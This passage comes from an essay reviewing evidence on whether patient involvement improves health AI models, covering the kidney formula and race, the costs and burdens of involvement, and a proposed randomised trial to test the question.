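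For their review, Rambach and colleagues selected studies that involved clinical staff. Doctors took part in nearly all of the studies, and patients in only a few. Most teams did not discuss fairness or bias with participants, but in four studies participants raised related concerns themselves, including that a model might work less well for some groups of patients. The review is therefore decent evidence that doctors and nurses can change a model, but much weaker evidence about patients or race.

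A few accounts describe patients making a difference. One of the nine projects that Long and colleagues examined involved a model that predicts death, meant to identify patients who should talk with a doctor about their wishes for future care. The team interviewed 17 patients, clinicians and designers, who disagreed about matters such as who should see the prediction. The designers then decided to look for other ways to fit the model into daily work, and to make clear that hospitals should use the prediction only to arrange these conversations. These decisions concerned how hospitals would use the model, which can matter as much to patients as its inputs.

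*Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* mentions two more cases in which involving people influenced decisions. When a community rebuilt a flawed algorithm for kidney transplants, patients influenced the moral trade-offs. In a project on severe mental illness, patients and members of the public led researchers to focus on explainable AI, meaning systems that can show how they reached an answer.

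These stories are plausible, but each describes one project with no comparison. For instance, the model for detecting child abuse was about 90% accurate, but nobody knows how accurate it would have been if the developers had worked alone. No published study appears to have compared versions of the same health model built with and without patients' involvement.

Research outside AI has a similar weakness. Lammons and colleagues reviewed 27 reviews and found that studies often don't report what involvement achieved. Those that do mostly asked researchers and contributors afterwards what they thought had changed, and did little to check the answers against other evidence. They most often reported effects on contributors, researchers and the early stages of research.

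In *Data Sources and Analytic Approaches Used to Evaluate the Impact*, 67 of 100 randomly chosen child health studies reported that involving people affected the research process. This seems more encouraging, but the 100 studies came from reviews about the effects of involvement, so studies with no effects to report were probably less likely to be included.

### Whether health improves

The best evidence on health comes from randomised trials in other areas of care. *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* pooled 23 trials with 136,265 participants. In four large trials, researchers randomly assigned whole groups, some of which got maternity services that members of the public had helped to develop and deliver. Fewer newborns died in those groups, but deaths among mothers did not fall. In other trials, involving patients made information leaflets easier to understand.

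The fall in newborn deaths shows that involvement can be part of a programme that improves health. But the public helped deliver these services as well as design them, so the trials can't show how much of the benefit came from their part in the design. All 23 trials also had a moderate or high risk of bias. A hospital that asks ten patients about the inputs to a risk model is doing something very different and shouldn't expect a similar result.

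Among decisions about race, the kidney formula comes closest to linking patient involvement to a changed decision and better health. Two patients sat on the task force, the formula changed, and Black candidates received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings after the waiting-time correction. But that figure compares transplant rates before and after the correction, so it does not show what a task force without patients would have done. Students and several hospitals had already rejected the race term, and the task force's sponsors had said publicly that it should be removed. The claim that patients would have kept race out of the birth calculator also depends on what a different group would have decided, which is unknown.

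Other cases show that health organizations can remove race from a formula with little help from patients. The lung specialists also recommended removing race, after a workshop of clinicians and researchers. In New York, all six health systems that worked on the kidney formula replaced it, although only 44% of the coalition's teams filed a plan to engage patients. The removal of race is therefore poor evidence that patients improved the kidney decision, though they may have done so in ways that didn't affect the choice of formula, such as by pressing for a clearer explanation.

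Simply comparing projects that involve patients with projects that don't wouldn't show whether involvement makes a difference. Teams that recruit patients probably have more money and time, and care more about equity to begin with, so their models might be fairer even if they hadn't involved patients. Projects where involvement went badly are also less likely to publish an account of it.

### What involvement costs

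Suppose a hospital has 12 models and asks ten patients to attend six two-hour meetings about each model. The patients would spend 1,440 hours in meetings. At $50 per patient per meeting, the rate that the research project on racism and kidney failure paid its advisers, the fees would come to $36,000. Many hospitals could afford this, though the staff time needed to prepare the meetings and respond to the advice would probably cost more than the fees.

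In the studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, lack of time often limited how deeply people could take part. Only a few studies reported paying participants or giving them protected time. Most of these participants were clinicians who could treat the meetings as part of their job, which patients can't do. *The importance of lived experience* (Mah, 2025) reports that members of a patient group found the work rewarding but complained of late payments, poor communication and too little acknowledgement, all of which would cost little to fix.

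The burden also falls unevenly. If 10% of a hospital's patients are Black and it reserves half the seats on every panel for them, each Black patient is nine times as likely to be asked as any other patient. The hospital would be trying to include a group it had neglected, but the same few people could have to explain racism to one project team after another. They may reasonably stop replying, especially if nobody tells them what happened as a result of their advice.

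Researchers seldom measure this fatigue. Hospitals could reduce it by sharing panels, rotating members, and reading the feedback patients have already given on other projects before asking for more.

### A study that could settle the matter

A convincing study would have to separate the effect of patients from the effect of extra time and money. Suppose a research funder gives 75 teams of developers the same brief and the same patient records. Each team has to build a model that picks out people who need a nurse's help after leaving hospital. The funder assigns the teams at random to three groups of 25:

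| Group | Who decides | What patients do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | Developers and clinicians | Nothing, but the team gets the same extra meetings and money |
| Advisory panel | Developers and clinicians | Ten patients advise from the start |
| Deciding panel | Developers, clinicians and patients | Ten patients must approve the purpose, the inputs and the cutoff |

The organisers would recruit both kinds of panel the same way, with enough members from each racial group the model affects. Before the first meeting, every team would write down its plan, including whether it intended to use race. Reviewers who didn't know which study group a team was in would later compare the plan with the finished model. With 25 teams in each study group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference if 30% of the expert teams and 70% of the deciding panels made an important change.

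A model can change without improving, so the organisers would test every model on patients from other hospitals who had reported their own race, and count missed cases and false alarms for each racial group. They should survey patients who had not sat on any panel to decide how much each error matters, because otherwise the panels would be judging the models by their own preferences.

Measuring effects on health is much harder, because most patients would get the same care whichever model the hospital used. Coots and colleagues found that including race left the recommendation unchanged for 95–98% of people. Suppose two models disagree about 5% of patients, and the better recommendation cuts those patients' risk of returning to hospital from 10% to 8%. Across all patients, the rate of return falls only from 10% to 9.9%. A trial that compared all patients would need about 1.4 million in each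 group to detect that difference reliably.

A cheaper trial would have each hospital run two models, one from a team with a deciding panel and one from an expert-only team, and enrol only the patients on whom the models disagree. A computer would randomly choose which model's recommendation each patient got. The trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group, which would mean running both models on roughly 130,000 people. An equally reliable answer for Black patients alone would require about 3,200 Black patients in each group, so the organisers should recruit hospitals that treat many Black patients. Researchers would also record whether nurses followed the recommendations, because a better model can't help patients if staff ignore it.

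Some people will object to deliberately leaving patients out of a third of the teams. But most health AI projects seem to leave them out already, and this study would at least test whether doing so causes harm. A funder that already requires involvement could drop the expert-only group and compare panels that advise with panels that decide.

If expert-only teams did as well as panels that included patients, given the same time and money, the case for involvement would have to rest on fairness and legitimacy. If panels where patients advise and panels where patients vote both beat the experts by the same margin, hospitals would have a medical reason to listen to patients but not to give them a vote. Patients could still demand a vote because they bear the risk.
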